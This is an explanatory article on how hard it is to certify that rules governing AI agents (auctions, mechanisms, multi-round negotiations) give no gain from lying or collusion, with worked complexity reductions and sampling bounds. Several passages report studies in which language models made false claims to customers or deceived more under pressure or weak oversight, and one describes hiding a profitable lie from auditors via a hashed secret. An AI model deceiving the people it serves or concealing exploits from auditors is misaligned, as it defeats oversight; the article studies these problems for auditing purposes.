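# The computational difficulty of certifying incentives among AI agents

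## What an incentive audit of AI agents asks

An incentive audit checks whether the rules under which agents deal with one another let an agent gain by lying, or a group of agents gain by colluding, compared with dealing honestly. Economists have long studied this question in auctions, school admissions and elections. It now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because companies use AI agents to bid, buy and negotiate. AI agents are systems that choose actions or make reports, often for a principal, the person or firm they serve. If an auditor could certify that honesty pays under a given set of rules, people who rely on the agents' reports would have less reason to worry about whether each agent is disposed to lie.

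Game theory defines what it means for an agent to gain by lying. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, so it can be used to study how hard it is to check whether an agent can gain by lying. For several of the most natural claims an auditor might want to certify, no method is likely to be both exact and fast in every case. Many of these claims become manageable if the auditor weakens them, for instance by bounding the average gain from lying instead of ruling out any gain.

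### Games, mechanisms and a small auction

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. A strategy is either one action or a random mixture of several, and a profile lists one strategy per player. Write $u_i(s)$ for agent $i$'s expected payoff under the profile $s$, and $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone else. The agent's regret is the most it could have gained by switching alone:

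$$R_i(s) = \max_{a}\, u_i(a, s_{-i}) - u_i(s).$$

In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's regret is zero. In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, no agent's regret exceeds ε. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, though in some games the players must randomize to reach one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the only equilibrium has both players choosing each move with equal probability.

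The ε is partly necessary because equilibrium probabilities in games with three or more players can be irrational even when every payoff is rational, so a computer cannot write them out as fractions, as Goldberg (2011) explains in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*. Goldberg also cites a warning from Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis that in a three-player game an ε-equilibrium can lie as far as possible from every exact equilibrium, even for exponentially small ε. A small ε therefore limits what an agent could gain by deviating, but does not show that the agents behave roughly as they would in an exact equilibrium.

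A mechanism, such as an auction, is a set of rules that turns agents' reports or actions into outcomes and payments. Each agent has a type, which is its private information, such as what a task is worth to it. The mechanism can use only what the agent reports.

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, uses an auction small enough to solve by hand. An agent bids for a task worth 200 to its principal. It faces one rival, whose bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 300, so a bid of $b$ wins with probability $b/300$. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and the expected payoff is

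$$(200 - b)\cdot \frac{b}{300}.$$

An honest bid of 200 wins two times in three but earns nothing, because the price equals the agent's value. A bid of 100 wins one time in three and earns a profit of 100 when it does, for an expected payoff of 33.3. No other bid does better, so the most the agent can gain by lying is 33.3.

In a second-price auction the highest bidder still wins but pays the other bid. The expected payoff becomes

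$$\frac{1}{300}\int_0^b (200 - c)\,dc = \frac{b}{300}\left(200 - \frac{b}{2}\right),$$

which peaks at the honest bid of 200. Bidding lower throws away profitable wins, and bidding higher adds only wins at a loss. Here lying gains 0.

| Bid | Expected payoff, first-price | Expected payoff, second-price |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| 200 (honest) | 0 | 66.7 |
| 300 | −100 | 50.0 |

### Degrees of truthfulness

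Incentive compatibility is the property that an agent does best by reporting its type truthfully. It comes in several strengths, which differ in what the agent may know about the others. Write $u_i(t_i;\, r_i, r_{-i})$ for the payoff to an agent of type $t_i$ that reports $r_i$ while the others report $r_{-i}$. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible, up to ε, if

$$u_i(t_i;\, t_i, r_{-i}) \;\ge\; u_i(t_i;\, r_i, r_{-i}) - \varepsilon$$

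for every type, every false report and every combination of reports by the others. Setting ε to zero gives the exact property, which the second-price auction has. The Bayesian version, which Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, set out for exact truthfulness, assumes that the others report honestly and takes an average over their types:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t_{-i}}\, u_i(t_i;\, t_i, t_{-i}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t_{-i}}\, u_i(t_i;\, r_i, t_{-i}) - \varepsilon.$$

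This must still hold for each type the agent might have. In *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) call this the ex-interim version and distinguish it from a weaker ex-ante version, which also averages over the agent's own type.

The choice greatly affects the number on the certificate. In the first-price auction above, suppose the agent's own value is also equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 300, and the rival bids its true value. An agent with value $v$ does best by bidding $v/2$, which earns it an expected $v^2/1200$ more than bidding honestly. This gain averages 25 over all values and is largest, at 75, for an agent with a value of 300. In the worst case over rival bids, that agent's gain is nearly 300, because if the rival bid close to 0, the agent could win by bidding slightly more and keep almost all of its value. An auditor could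 correctly report any of these three figures as the auction's ε.

### What it means to reward deception or collusion

In the sense that an auditor can test, rules reward deception when some agent has a positive gain from misreporting. This includes behavior that merchants would not consider fraud, such as offering 100 for something worth 200. Balcan and colleagues observe that most real-world auctions use first-price rules, which give everyone a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. They list legitimate reasons for such designs: the rules are easier to explain, and truthful mechanisms may require bidders to value every possible bundle of goods or may leak their private information. A positive gain is therefore not evidence that the designer did something wrong, but people who use the reports can use it to judge how far to take them at face value.

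Rules reward collusion when a group gains jointly from coordinated play. Suppose two agents in a second-price auction value the task at 200 and 150. If both bid honestly, the first wins, pays 150 and gains 50. If the second agrees to bid 0, the first pays nothing and gains 200, which leaves the pair 150 better off and the seller 150 worse off. Neither agent could have gained by lying alone, so an auction that gives no individual agent a reason to lie can still reward collusion. An auditor can also test for collusion by comparing prices with the competitive level, here 150. That test needs no evidence of an agreement, but it does need a defensible estimate of the competitive price.

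### Incentives and observed lies

An agent can misreport without any incentive to do so. Barthe and colleagues cite a scheme that matches psychology students in Israel to graduate programmes. Nearly 20% of applicants obviously misrepresented their preferences, even though honest ranking was their best strategy. Language models make the same kind of mistake. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) put four older models into second-price auctions, where a bidder gains nothing by misreporting its value. Values ranged from 0 to 49 dollars, and all four models bid below their values on average, by between 0.5 dollars (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 5.3 dollars (Gemma 3 27B). Four newer models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, bid within a few cents of their values under the standard wording. But when the experimenters described the same payment rule as a "price to win" set by the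 other bids, Claude Sonnet 5 missed its value by 8.7 dollars on average, largely because it worked out the correct bid for a first-price auction instead.

Such errors can be hard to spot from outcomes. In the auction experiments in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), one model was perfectly truthful and llama-3.1-8b-instant almost never was, yet the results could look equally efficient.

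Conversely, an agent sometimes tells the truth even though it has a reason to lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. Before each conversation, a neutral question established that the model knew what the customer was owed, so that ignorance could not explain a false claim. The model then received a business objective that favoured denying payment, but no instruction to lie. Some models rarely made false claims under that incentive, while others made them in several lines of business.

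Incentives still matter. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed only in whether the prompt added pressure, a reward, weak oversight or a conflict between goals. These additions raised the rate of deception in every model and every family of tasks. For GPT 5.6-Sol on long-running tasks, the rate rose from 1.5% to 47.8%. Only some of the additions were rewards, so the figures are better as evidence that circumstances affect deception than as a measure of how models respond to payoffs.

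Such tests also differ from an audit in how they specify the incentive. In both benchmarks the incentive is a passage of text, and nobody knows how strongly it motivates the model. An audit avoids this problem by assuming a payoff, usually the principal's profit, and calculating how much a lie would add to it, so the result is only as relevant as the assumed payoff.

### Five claims an auditor might certify

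The claims are easy to confuse, and a small game helps separate them. In the stag hunt, with Goldberg's payoffs, two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both choose the stag, each gets 8. A hunter who chooses the hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. The game has three equilibria: both hunt the stag, both hunt the hare, or each picks the stag with probability 1/8.

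- **These agents, as deployed, have no profitable deviation.** This concerns the regret of one known profile. Two agents that always hunt the hare pass, because either would drop from 1 to 0 by switching alone.
- **Truth-telling is optimal under these rules.** The second-price auction passes even if the agents now using it bid badly. The first-price auction fails, although agents that shade their bids by exactly the right amount would have no regret.
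- **No bad equilibrium exists.** Here the auditor has to consider every equilibrium, including those that nobody has yet observed. The stag hunt fails, since the hare equilibrium leaves each hunter with 1 when 8 was available.
- **The agents will reach a good equilibrium.** That depends on how the agents learn and where they start, which the payoffs alone do not settle.
- **No group gains by acting together.** The hare hunters fail this one, because a joint switch would bring each of them 7 more. That switch harms nobody, unlike the bidders' deal at the seller's expense, so an auditor who finds a joint gain still has to ask who pays for it.

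An audit can also use weaker standards. One is correlated equilibrium, in which agents follow recommendations from a shared source and none has a reason to disobey. Another is a limit on calibrated regret, which compares an agent's record with how it would have done under the best rule for replacing each action it played with another.

AI agents complicate the claim about truth-telling because a principal reports to its agent, which then reports to the mechanism. In the first-price auction, a principal whose true value is 200 should claim 100 if its agent bids the stated value, but should claim 200 if its agent bids half the stated value. Dube proves that, in general, the most a principal can gain by lying to its agent equals the agent's regret measured only against actions that some report would have produced. A certificate that honest reporting is optimal for principals therefore applies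 to a particular combination of rules and agents, and replacing either can invalidate it.

### How hard the checks can be

Complexity theorists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input, such as $n^2$, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like $2^n$. Fifty agents with two possible types each have $2^{50}$ combinations of types, more than a quadrillion, which is too many for an ordinary audit to check one by one.

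The class P contains, roughly, the problems that an efficient method can solve. NP contains yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has evidence that one can check efficiently, even if finding the evidence is hard. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares this to a jigsaw or a Sudoku. "Does a profitable lie exist?" is in NP whenever the mechanism runs fast, because an auditor who is given the agents' types, their reports and the lie can run the mechanism once with the truth and once with the lie, then compare the payoffs. The class coNP contains the problems for which a "no" has easily checked evidence, such as "Is this mechanism free of profitable lies?" One counterexample refutes the claim that a mechanism is free of them, but certifying the claim is harder because nobody knows a general way to give short evidence that there are no counterexamples.

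#P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist. It enters through averages, because the expected gain from a lie adds up the results over all the types the other agents might have. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since a correct count also reveals whether the number is zero.

PPAD covers certain searches in which a solution must exist. Goldberg illustrates this with a maze that has one entrance, where the task is to find a dead end or a fork. One must exist, because a path that never forks must eventually stop. But if the maze is exponentially large and a short program specifies where its walls are, knowing this is of little help in finding the spot. Finding a Nash equilibrium is a similar problem. Constantinos Daskalakis, Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, with improvements by Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, proved it PPAD-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in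 the class, even for two players. It could hardly be NP-complete (among the hardest problems in NP), because the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. According to the lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), this is why the subject needed customised classes. Finding an equilibrium that guarantees a player a certain payoff, however, is NP-complete.

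The proofs behind these labels are reductions. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is an efficient way to turn any case of X into a case of Y, and any solution to that case of Y back into a solution to the original case of X. A fast method for Y would then give a fast method for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. Goldberg gives an example relevant to AI agents in identical roles. It turns any two-player game into a symmetric one, where both players have the same actions and payoffs, and every equilibrium of the new game yields an equilibrium of the original. Symmetry therefore does not make equilibria easier to find in general.

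If unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP hold, these hardness results rule out an auditing method that is exact and fast on every input. Goldberg grants that PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. The results don't show that a particular deployment is hard to check. The auction with one rival took a few lines of algebra, and Dube notes that the gain from lying is easy to compute whenever the types and messages fit into explicit tables. Aaronson answers the objection that worst cases may be unusual by saying that nearly all complexity theorists also believe some NP problems are hard on average, a belief on which modern cryptography rests. That is a fair answer for the theory, but the auctions and negotiations that firms actually run may not be among the hard cases. The worst case deserves the most weight when the party under audit writes the rules or supplies the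 agents, because that party can look for a design in which a profitable lie is hard to find.

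## Why checking the deployed agents can be intractable

The simplest of the five claims is that no deployed agent would gain by deviating from its current strategy. The auditor already knows the strategies, so it only has to test whether they form an equilibrium, not find one. How long the test takes depends mainly on how the game is written down.

### Games written out as tables

Suppose the auditor has a table of every agent's payoff for every combination of actions, and knows the probability $s_j(a_j)$ with which each agent $j$ plays each action $a_j$. If agent $i$ switches to action $a$, it can expect

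$$u_i(a, s_{-i}) = \sum_{a_{-i}} u_i(a, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} s_j(a_j).$$

The auditor calculates the agent's expected payoff from each action, takes the largest and subtracts what the agent earns now. The auditor doesn't need to test random mixtures of actions, because a mixture's expected payoff is a weighted average of its actions' payoffs and so cannot exceed the best of them. In the stag hunt, if each hunter picks the stag with probability 1/8, the stag earns an average of 8 × 1/8 = 1 and the hare also earns 1, so neither hunter can gain by switching.

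Each sum has at most as many terms as the table has entries, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the table. But with $n$ agents and two actions each, the table has $n \cdot 2^n$ payoffs, or about $5.6 \times 10^{16}$ for fifty agents. A real deployment computes payoffs with a program, such as an auction's code, which may be only a few hundred lines long. Such a program is a succinct description of the game. An efficient check must then be fast relative to the length of the program, and computing the sum above is too slow by that standard.

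### Many actions and many agents

In *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012) worked out how hard the check is for circuit games, in which a network of logic gates computes the payoffs. These games cover essentially any payoff rule that a computer can evaluate quickly. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The auditor must accept a profile that is a Nash equilibrium and reject one that is not an ε-equilibrium. If a profile is an ε-equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, the auditor may give either answer.

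One source of difficulty is the number of actions. An agent whose action is a string of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible actions, and any of the others might be better than its current one. With two players, or any fixed number, the check is coNP-complete for every ε below 1.

Having many agents causes a different difficulty. With fifty agents and two actions each, the auditor has only a hundred comparisons to make, one for each action of each agent. But when the other agents randomize, the payoff from each action is an average over $2^{49}$ combinations. Schoenebeck and Vadhan show how hard the check can be with a game in which one agent chooses between a sure payoff of 1/2 and the output of a circuit. The circuit's $n$ inputs are the actions of $n$ other agents, who play a guessing game in pairs that leads each to choose between its two actions with equal probability. If the circuit outputs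 1 on $m$ of its $2^n$ inputs, choosing the circuit earns $m/2^n$ on average. An agent that chooses the circuit therefore has no profitable deviation exactly when $m$ is at least half of $2^n$. An auditor who can check this profile can tell whether a circuit outputs 1 on at least half of its inputs, which is enough to solve any counting problem in #P.

This second difficulty disappears if the auditor tolerates small gains. If $m$ is one short of half, the agent could gain only $1/2^n$ by switching, which is less than a quadrillionth for fifty inputs. An auditor who ignores gains below 0.01 can simulate random plays and compare average payoffs.

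| How the game is described | Zero or exponentially small ε | Fixed ε, such as 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tables listing only the agents that affect each payoff | P | P |
| Circuit, fixed number of agents, many actions | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Circuit, many agents, two actions each | P^#P-complete | BPP-complete |
| Circuit, many agents, many actions | coNP^#P-complete | coMA-complete |

P^#P contains the problems that an efficient method could solve if given instant answers to counting problems, and coNP^#P adds a search for a counterexample. BPP contains the problems that an efficient randomized method solves with a small chance of error, which complexity theorists generally regard as tractable. coMA is like coNP, except that checking a counterexample may take a randomized method. So in the last row, allowing a tolerance makes the averaging easy, but the search for a counterexample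 remains. If the agents do not randomize, there is nothing to average, and the check takes polynomial time when each agent has two actions but remains coNP-complete when agents have many.

### A mechanism that hides a profitable lie

Schoenebeck and Vadhan prove the coNP result using a game with one player, who can either take a payoff of 0 or choose the input to a circuit and receive its output as the payoff. The same idea gives a mechanism whose truthfulness is hard to check.

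Start with a logical formula φ over $n$ true-or-false variables, and write an assignment of values to them as a string of $n$ bits. The satisfiability problem asks whether any string makes φ true. Now take one agent whose type is either a string of $n$ bits or an extra type called "blank". The agent reports a type $r$, cares only about money, and receives

$$p(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r \text{ is a string that makes } \varphi \text{ true,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

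If no string makes φ true, every report earns 0 and nobody can gain by lying. If some string $x$ makes φ true, an agent of type blank earns 0 by being honest and 1 by reporting $x$. Truth-telling is therefore optimal for every type exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. Constructing the mechanism from φ takes little more work than copying φ, so a fast test of truthfulness would also be a fast test of unsatisfiability, which is coNP-complete. The blank type is needed for formulas that every string satisfies. Without it, every type would earn 1 by being honest, so the mechanism would be truthful even though φ is satisfiable.

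With three bits one can do the check by hand. Let φ be

$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3),$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Of the eight strings, only 101 and 010 satisfy it, so a blank agent gains 1 by reporting either. Now add the two clauses $(x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$ and $(\lnot x_2 \lor x_3)$, which require $x_2$ and $x_3$ to be equal. That rules out both strings, and honesty becomes optimal for every type. The two payment rules look much alike, and the only sure way to tell them apart is to solve the formula. With 300 bits there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ strings, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula.

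The largest gain from lying in this mechanism is either 0 or 1, the full range of payments, so an auditor who tolerates a gain of 0.99 faces the same problem as one who tolerates none. Averaging the gain over the agent's own type does not make the problem easier either. Adding ten more bits to the formula and requiring them all to equal 1 ensures that fewer than one string in a thousand can satisfy it. If the types are equally likely, the average gain is then above 0.99 when the formula is satisfiable and 0 when it is not.

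Dube instead uses the other agents' types as the variables of the formula φ. Each of $k$ other agents reports a single bit. The first agent can give its honest report, which is worth 0 to it, or one lie, which is worth 1 if the others' bits satisfy φ and 0 otherwise. The auditor has only one lie to check, but must check it against $2^k$ combinations of reports. The lie is better than honesty for at least one combination if and only if φ is satisfiable, so deciding whether a mechanism is exactly dominant-strategy incentive compatible is coNP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in coNP).

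If the others' bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected gain from the lie is

$$\frac{\text{number of strings that satisfy } \varphi}{2^k}.$$

For the three-clause formula above, the expected gain is 2/8, or 0.25. Computing the expected gain exactly means counting the satisfying strings, which is #P-hard. Certifying the weaker Bayesian version is much easier in this case, though, because the auditor can ignore very small expected gains and estimate larger ones by sampling types. For example, if $k$ is fifty and exactly one string satisfies φ, the worst-case gain over the others' reports is 1, while the expected gain is about $10^{-15}$. Dube's agents pass their principals' reports on unchanged, so the hardness comes from the rules of the mechanism, and replacing complicated AI agents with simple ones would not remove it.

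### Agents that act over many rounds

Many deployed agents negotiate or trade over several rounds, and an agent that lies in the first round may benefit only in the fifth. To test such an agent, the auditor holds the other agents' strategies fixed and asks how well the agent could do against them. This is a planning problem in which the other agents are part of the environment.

The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the state changes according to known probabilities. Here the state includes the other agents' private information and memory, most of which the deviating agent cannot see. What it sees is offers and messages, so it has to plan under partial observation. It can keep a belief β, a probability for each state, and update it after taking action $a$ and making observation $o$:

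$$\beta'(s) = \frac{\sum_{s'} \beta(s')\, \Pr(s \mid s', a)}{\sum_{s'' \text{ consistent with } o}\; \sum_{s'} \beta(s')\, \Pr(s'' \mid s', a)}$$

for each state $s$ consistent with $o$, and 0 for the rest.

Partial observation makes planning much harder. When the agent sees the whole state, long-established methods find the best plan in polynomial time. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that when the agent sees only part of the state and the number of steps is finite, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger.

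The proof turns each formula of the form "there is an $x_1$ such that for every $x_2$ there is an $x_3$ …" into a planning problem in which some plan reaches an expected payoff of 0 exactly when the formula is true. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Cano and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a formula with $p$ variables is false, every plan earns at most $-(1/2)^{p/2}$. If the deployed agent leaves at once for a payoff halfway between 0 and $-(1/2)^{p/2}$, it has a profitable deviation exactly when the formula is true. An auditor's check can therefore be as hard as the planning problem.

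That construction involves very small differences in payoff, but the problem remains hard even if a rougher answer is acceptable. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no efficient method can guarantee a plan within a constant factor of the best one, unless P equals PSPACE. They add that existing methods are fast and close to optimal on many problems, though they are not guaranteed to be so on all of them.

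If the interaction has no last step, the exact problem is undecidable, according to earlier work that Brice and colleagues cite. This means no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The exact problem remains undecidable when future payoffs are discounted, but an auditor can then compute an approximate answer. For example, if each round is worth at most 1 and a payoff loses 5% of its value with every round of delay, all the rounds after the first 200 are worth less than 0.001 in total. The auditor can ignore the later rounds and solve a problem with 200 steps.

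Two hundred steps is still far beyond what exact methods can handle. A plan may depend on everything the agent has observed. With three possible observations at each step, there are 243 histories of length five, and choosing one of four actions after each already gives about $10^{146}$ plans. Brice and colleagues tested a new exact algorithm on a slightly harder problem, in which the plan has to do well from each of several possible starting states. With a limit of one hour per problem, the longest problem they solved had seven steps and 32 reachable states. A problem with six steps and 192 states took 58 minutes.

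An auditor can make the problem easier by checking only simple deviations, such as memoryless plans, which assign one action to each observation. Lusena and colleagues note that deciding whether a memoryless plan with a positive payoff exists is NP-complete, so a profitable deviation of this kind is again short evidence that an auditor can check quickly. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers plans that may use memory but must have a short description. Finding the best such plan is complete for NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE, and even computing the exact expected payoff of a given plan is a hard counting problem. These restrictions fit some agents better than others, since a language model that keeps a transcript of the negotiation can carry out plans that a memoryless test would miss.

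Planning can be hard even with full visibility. If fifty yes-or-no facts describe the state of a market, there are $2^{50}$ states, and a short program can specify how they change. Lusena and colleagues show that finding even an approximately optimal plan from such a description is EXP-hard. Unlike most of the hardness results for audits, this one does not depend on an assumption such as P ≠ NP, because mathematicians have proved that P and EXP (the problems solvable in exponential time) are different.

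### Finding a lie and ruling one out

An auditor can easily confirm that a given lie is profitable in a one-round mechanism, but failing to find such a lie doesn't provide comparable evidence that the mechanism is truthful. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists expect, some truthful mechanisms have no short proof that they are truthful.

A failed search can therefore be very weak evidence that no profitable lie exists. Suppose exactly one string of fifty bits earns the payment in the formula mechanism. An auditor who tries a billion strings at random has less than one chance in a million of finding it. A search that used the structure of the formula would have better odds, but a report of finding no profitable lie is hard to interpret unless it also describes how the search worked and which lies it could have missed.

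One objection is that the agents face the same search as the auditor. If the auditor cannot find the profitable lie, perhaps the agents cannot either, in which case it will not affect what they do. Schoenebeck and Vadhan raise a related doubt about whether equilibria mean much when nobody can compute them. Dube likewise separates whether a profitable report exists from how easy it is to find.

The objection has some force when the rules were written in good faith and nobody has inside knowledge. But agents may make millions of attempts over the life of a deployment and learn from the results, while the auditor has a few weeks. And the designer of the rules may already know which report is profitable. For example, a designer could choose a secret string, tell it to one favoured bidder, and pay a bonus for any report with the same cryptographic hash (a scrambled version that is easy to compute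 but hard to reverse). An auditor reading the code would see the bonus but could not work out which report earns it, and a careful designer might disguise the bonus as well.

The designer should have to show that the mechanism is truthful. A designer who knows why it is truthful can often write a proof that a computer can check, as Barthe and colleagues did for a complicated mechanism. If the designer cannot produce a proof, the auditor can refuse to certify the claim even without finding a lie that would benefit an agent.

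### Prompts, menus and other report spaces

When an agent runs on a language model, the principal's report is a prompt, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{94}$ sequences of twenty tokens. Testing a few prompts does not show how the agent would respond to the rest, because similar prompts can produce different behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, changed its bids when given a different description of the same payment rule. If the model picks its words partly at random, the auditor also has to average over its possible answers to each prompt. A conversation adds the problem of planning over time.

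The payoff, however, depends on what the agent finally does. If it can only submit a whole-number bid from 0 to 300, the prompts lead to at most 301 different actions. By Dube's theorem, a principal's gain from misdescribing itself is at most the agent's regret against all 301. In the first-price auction with one rival, an agent that bids 100 when its principal honestly states a value of 200 has no regret, so no prompt of any length could earn that principal more. If the agent does have some regret, the auditor can calculate an upper bound on the gain with 301 easy calculations. The exact gain is harder to find because it depends on which bids the possible prompts would produce.

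Having many agents is not always a problem either. If fifty agents have two actions each and every payoff depends on the agent's own action and those of three others, the full description needs only 50 × 16 = 800 payoffs. In a first-price auction everyone can affect everyone else, but only through the highest rival bid. If the rivals bid independently and $F_j(b)$ is the chance that rival $j$ bids below $b$, a bidder with value $v$ can expect

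$$(v - b)\prod_j F_j(b),$$

ignoring ties. With fifty rivals that takes about fifty multiplications per bid, although the rivals' bids have $301^{50}$ combinations.

Dube ran a check of this size on 25 language models. Each model bid in the same first-price auction for principals with values from 100 to 300, and a cap unknown to the models reduced the part of any bid above 40 to two-fifths of its size. Dube gave each model 25 stated values, from 50 to 650, and compared the resulting payoffs. With every model, the principal could gain by misreporting. For a principal with a value of 200, most models bid 100, which the cap cut to 64, for an expected payoff of 29.0. Stating a value of 375 raised the capped bid to about 99 and the expected payoff to 33.3, which is 4.3 more than the principal got by reporting truthfully. The check covers all 25 stated values but not other ways of wording the request.

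In a second test, Dube offered five of the models a menu of four bids: a quarter, a half, three-quarters or all of the stated value. Four models chose half, which is optimal, and their principals had nothing to gain by lying. GPT-4o chose three-quarters, and its principals could have gained 9.4 on average by understating their values by about a third.

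## Estimating the gain from lying by sampling

When Dube tested 25 language models in a first-price auction, the distribution of the rival's bid was known, so a formula gave every expected payoff. An auditor of a real market rarely knows how the other agents' types are distributed, but may have records of past cases or a simulator that produces new ones. Averaging payoffs over these cases avoids the counting problem that makes exact averages intractable. The auditor can then claim, with a stated confidence, that no agent can expect to gain more than ε by lying, which is weaker than exact truthfulness.

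### The procedure

The auditor draws $N$ combinations of the other agents' types and chooses a set $G$ of lies to test, where each lie pairs a true type $t$ with a false report $r$. For each lie, it runs the mechanism on every sample, once with the truth and once with the lie, and averages the difference. The estimate is the largest average over all agents and lies:

$$\hat{\gamma} = \max_{i}\,\max_{(t,r)\in G}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[u_i\big(t;\, r, t_{-i}^{(j)}\big) - u_i\big(t;\, t, t_{-i}^{(j)}\big)\Big].$$

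The auditor then adds a margin in case the sample is unrepresentative.

Suppose an agent in the first-price auction has a value of 200, and the auditor has sampled five rival bids: 40, 90, 130, 210 and 280. Honest bidding earns 0. If the auditor tests only bids of 50, 100 and 150, the best is 100, which wins twice and earns 40 on average. If the auditor tests every whole number, the best is 91, which also wins twice and earns 43.6 on average. The true expected gain is 33.3.

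With few samples, the top bid looks best partly by chance, which tends to raise the estimated gain from lying. Testing too few lies lowers the estimate, because the auditor may miss the best one. Taking more samples reduces the first error but not the second.

### How many samples the auditor needs

Balcan and colleagues bound the sampling error for the Bayesian version of truthfulness, in which the other agents report honestly. With $n$ agents and payoffs between −1 and 1, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. No agent's true expected gain exceeds the largest average gain on the sample by more than

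$$2\sqrt{\frac{2d}{N}\ln\frac{eN}{d}} + 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}.$$

Here the maximum on the sample runs over every possible lie, not just those on the auditor's list. The first term accounts for the auditor comparing many lies on the same data. The more varied their payoffs, the more likely it is that one of them looks much better or worse than it is. The second term covers the ordinary chance of drawing an unlucky sample. Because there may be infinitely many lies, the bound depends on the pseudo-dimension $d$ instead of the number of lies. The pseudo-dimension measures how flexibly the payoffs can vary from sample to sample.

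To define it, take a few sample points and set a target payoff for each. If, for every way of dividing the points into "above target" and "not above target", some type and report produce exactly that division, the points are shattered. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set that can be shattered. In a first-price auction, a sample point is the highest rival bid. Take rival bids of 50 and 100, with targets of 60 and 20. Four combinations of value and bid produce all four divisions:

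| Value | Bid | Payoff against 50 (target 60) | Payoff against 100 (target 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 150 | 100, above | 100, above |
| 200 | 160 | 40, below | 40, above |
| 200 | 80 | 120, above | 0, below |
| 200 | 0 | 0, below | 0, below |

No set of three rival bids can be shattered. To earn more than a positive target against the highest bid, the agent must outbid all three, and it then earns the same amount against each. Shattering requires that this amount can exceed the target for either of the two lower bids without exceeding the target for the other. Each of those two targets would then have to be lower than the other, which is impossible. Balcan and colleagues also rule out the case where the highest bid's target is zero or negative, so the pseudo-dimension is 2 for any number of bidders.

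A rough version of the bound, which Dube uses, drops constants and logarithms of $N$. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the number of samples is about

$$\frac{d + \ln(n/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a dimension of 1, ten agents, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this gives (1 + ln 200)/0.0025, or roughly 2,500 samples. Halving the error would quadruple that number. Having a thousand agents instead of ten would raise it only to about 4,400, if the dimension stayed at 1.

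The constants in the full bound, however, raise the number of samples considerably. With the same figures, the bound gives about 71,000 samples for payoffs between −1 and 1, and about 16,000 for payoffs between 0 and 1, because halving the range halves the error. An auditor who took only the 2,500 samples given by the rough formula could not use this theorem to claim an error of 0.05. Even an error of 0.05 is not especially precise, since in an auction with values up to 300 it corresponds to 15, nearly half of the 33.3 that the agent in the example could gain.

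The guarantee also depends on what the sample contains. Balcan and colleagues assume that the auditor can draw from the true distribution of types, and that each agent's type is independent of the others'. Two suppliers that buy the same raw material would violate the second assumption, since their costs rise and fall together. Dube instead draws the other agents' types conditional on the type of the agent being tested. The first assumption is harder to meet, because market records contain reports, which may differ from the types wherever agents gain from lying. An auditor can replay the recorded reports, but the result then measures an agent's gain from lying when the others report as they did, rather than when they report honestly.

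### Violations too rare to sample

Sampling cannot establish the dominant-strategy version of truthfulness, because the sample may never include the worst combination of the other agents' reports. If a lie benefits an agent against only one of the $2^{50}$ combinations that fifty other agents can produce, an auditor could sample for years without finding it.

For auctions in which each agent's type is a single number, Milionis and Pires (2026) offer a partial substitute for certification in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*. Their test relies on Roger Myerson's theorem that some payment rule makes honest bidding a dominant strategy exactly when raising a bid, with the others held fixed, never reduces what the bidder receives. The test picks an agent and the others' bids at random, then compares what the agent receives at two of its possible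 bids. If the agent receives less at the higher bid, the mechanism fails, and the auditor has a counterexample. The test never rejects a mechanism that satisfies Myerson's condition.

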